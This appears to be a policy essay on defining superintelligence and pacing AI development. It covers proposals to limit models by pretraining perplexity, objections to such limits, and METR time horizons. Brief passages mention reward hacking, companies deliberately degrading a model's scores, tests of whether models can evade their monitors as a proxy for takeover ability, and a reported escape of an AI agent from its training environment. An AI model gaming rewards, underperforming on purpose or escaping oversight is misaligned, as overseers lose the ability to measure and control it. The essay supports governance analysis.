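Lawmakers then have to decide whether it is worse for a definition to cover too much or too little. Westover and Sheffield faced a similar choice in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), which proposes limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that companies can't escape by relabelling their work and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions but would also restrict safety research. They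 choose a narrower definition that will still sometimes count harmless work, because they consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up progress.

A broad definition is sensible when wrongly including a system does little harm. If a law only requires companies to test a system and report the results, wrongly including a protein-folding program creates some unnecessary paperwork. If the law bans the system, the same mistake could keep people from getting a new medicine, so a ban needs a narrower definition.

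### Campaigns, products and an executive order

The best-known proposal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

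This wording is close to Bostrom's and sets a high threshold. It leaves out human-level AI, medical tools and the system that excels only at hacking, persuasion and strategy. It doesn't specify how large a lead is significant, or whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. It also describes a finished machine, but the ban is on development, when there is no model to test yet. To enforce the ban, regulators would need something they could measure beforehand, such as the computing power a company planned to use.

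Companies use the word "superintelligence" for things they want to sell. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He meant AI that helps each person pursue their own goals, and he contrasted it with AI that a central owner directs towards automating all valuable work. This distinction is about who controls the system. The letter sets no minimum level of performance, so a very good assistant might qualify without surpassing the best humans at anything.

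In November 2025 Suleyman, who then led Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, tends to concentrate on particular fields such as medicine, and stays within limits. A superhuman diagnostic system would qualify, although Bostrom would call it a superintelligence only with the label "medical" attached. It would not even be an AGI by the definition Suleyman wrote with Bhaskar, because it excels in only one field. Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence also requires good behaviour, so a machine that escaped human control would not qualify, however capable it was. A promise to build only humanist superintelligence is therefore a promise about safety, and the name is no evidence that anyone can keep it.

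The US government uses the term most broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. The main definition in federal law covers roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

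| Use | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Human-level and specialised AI, however dangerous |
| Meta | Assistants that serve an individual's goals | AI that a central owner uses to automate all work |
| Microsoft | Very advanced AI that serves people, often in one field | Highly autonomous AI without limits |
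| US executive order | All AI | Nothing that counts as AI |

The order doesn't change any company's duties, because those depend on the legal definition. But it could easily confuse the public debate, because the government's term covers spam filters, which the scientists who want a prohibition don't object to. A voter who reads that the government supports Super Intelligence and that scientists want to prohibit superintelligence may reasonably think the two sides disagree about the same thing.

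Business leaders have begun to talk in the same way. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" on calls with investors in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. The writer, Amanda Caswell, says we should expect evidence before accepting the new term. That is fair, but evidence can't show that a system is superintelligent until the speaker says what would count as superintelligence.

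### A limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different kind of rule on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose that companies limit the distance between AI and humanity. Their two principles, quoted in Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new threshold.

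A limit relative to people makes sense if control depends on understanding. Altman and Brockman write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, with exactly the goals we intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports this reasoning and adds that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. A person with better tools can supervise a smarter machine, so the limit is designed to move with human performance.

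The proposal leaves out most of what would make it a rule. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which goes a little too far, because a limit that moves only after a company proves its safeguards is still a limit. But until someone sets the first limit, no existing or planned model can break it.

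OpenAI does suggest a yardstick, a measure called perplexity, which it describes as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the words that actually came. Suppose the text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4:

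1. Multiply the probabilities, which gives 1/256.
2. Take the fourth root, because there are four words. This gives 1/4, the geometric mean.
3. Divide 1 by the result. The perplexity is 4.

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. This is the negative of the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend for weather forecasts.

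Some words are hard to predict without understanding the subject. If a text reads "17 × 23 =", only a model that can multiply, or has memorised the answer, will give 391 a high probability. Predicting Pakistani-style or Scottish spelling, the plot of a novel or the next line of a proof takes other knowledge and skills. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training models to predict text. He describes this as training a compressor, which is equivalent because a model that predicts a text better can store it in less space. A word the model gives a probability of 1/4 takes two binary digits to store, while a word with a probability of 1/2 takes only one.

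He published the scores of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration might be an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it is probably real, but he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has doubts about the shape of the curve and that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

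Mowshowitz also warns that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the word "superhuman" equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits it into "super" and "human" and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. Measuring the loss per letter would remove this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had trained on.

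### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. He objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

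The first objection follows from how companies train models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures the result. Then comes reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and science problems. Perplexity doesn't register what the model learns there. The figures that Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* show how much that can be. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

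| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. The exact gaps between scores depend on how Epoch spaces its index, but the order of the models is enough for his argument.

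Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, two years of progress would take a little under four with such a limit. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, and they might progress faster than this if a limit gave them a reason to put all their effort into later training.

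Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining could replace a safer route to a given ability with a more dangerous one. A company that may not improve its pretraining can still take a weaker pretrained model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning. The model may then learn to collect rewards in ways its designers never wanted, like the game-playing programs that went round in circles. This worry is serious, but nobody has yet compared the two routes at equal levels of ability.

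The measure is easy to game because a company facing a limit wants its model to score badly, the reverse of the usual incentive on a benchmark. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on normal English is infinite. A less extreme version also works. If a company takes a model that gives every word a probability of 1/4 and retrains it to give one word in every hundred a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, the model's perplexity rises from 4 to about 6.25, although it predicts the other 99 words exactly as well as before.

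Auditors would notice a missing Z, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its tokens or trained its model to predict several words at once, because the company could have good reasons for doing so.

Larsen and colleagues would adopt the limit anyway, as one measure among several. They accept that companies would keep discovering better training methods while it lasted, and might use them all at once when it ended. They argue that the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Their most worrying point is that reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably find ways to build more intelligent systems without breaking the limit.

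Rules based on computing power have a similar weakness. Nicholas Caputo warned of it in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when many governments were writing laws that assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI. His suggestion that pretraining was reaching its limits was wrong, judging by how fast the loss fell in 2026. But he was right that a rule aimed at one source of progress misses the others. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold above which California's 2025 law treats a model as a frontier model.

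### Human level at predicting text

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, so their measure should show how AI compares with people. Perplexity can be measured for people too, since a person can guess the next word and say how confident they are. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues did this in a 2022 paper, *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, and found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that was much worse than most adults at reasoning.

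Measured by how well it predicts text, AI passed the human level years before anyone thought it needed limiting. People are bad at this task partly because they never practise it. A novelist may write far better than a small language model and still be worse at guessing how someone else's sentence continues. If a model's perplexity were half a person's, we could infer nothing from that about whether the person could supervise it.

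The other end of the scale is also unclear. Perplexity has a lowest possible value for any text, because some words are impossible to predict. For example, no reader, however intelligent, can predict better than chance whether a report of a fair coin toss will say "heads". Pachocki lists the fact that this limit is unknown among the difficulties with his proposal. Nobody knows how close current models are to it, or what a model near it could do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

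Brock (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. This counts against the phrase "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", but less against using a number in a rule. A legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol works because accidents become more likely as the level rises, even if the level isn't a measure of bad driving. A limit on AI would need a similar connection between its number and the danger. Perplexity is only loosely connected to danger, as o3 and GPT-4.5 show.

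The first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The comparison with humans would then come from that monitoring, and companies would use perplexity mainly to decide when to stop and check.

### Time horizons

METR measures AI models against human performance. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then test which ones a model can complete. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes nearly all tasks that take a person an hour, half of those that take eight hours and almost none that take a week, its time horizon is eight hours, even if it finishes the eight-hour tasks in ten minutes.

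The leading models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in roughly 22 months.

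Hours are much easier to interpret than a loss of 0.876, though a horizon that is twice as long doesn't make a model twice as intelligent. A manager who learns that a model can do 27-hour tasks half the time knows roughly which jobs to give it and how carefully to check its work. Because METR tests finished models, the measure also includes whatever they learned from reinforcement learning.

Time horizons, though, would be least useful as a limit on superintelligence where Altman and Brockman most need a limit. Measuring a one-year horizon requires paying skilled people to work on single tasks for a year. A task that no human can do has no human working time, so it can't be placed on the scale, and those are the tasks that would distinguish a mind of higher quality from a fast one. The results also come mainly from software, so they are weak evidence about persuasion, where a dangerous ability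 might show up in a ten-minute conversation.

| Measure | Includes reinforcement learning? | Where people are on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | Behind small models from 2020 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Not marked |
| Time horizon | Yes | Their working time is the unit |

According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes combining a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of building new models, and our ability to monitor them, deserve at least as much attention as performance measures.

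The test of evading monitors comes closest to the abilities that a takeover would require. It also compares AI with people in the way that matters for control, since a model that fails against today's monitors may succeed if it improves faster than they do. Evaluators can run this test without settling whether a system is superintelligent. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 without settling that question, because an AI agent had escaped from its closed training environment.
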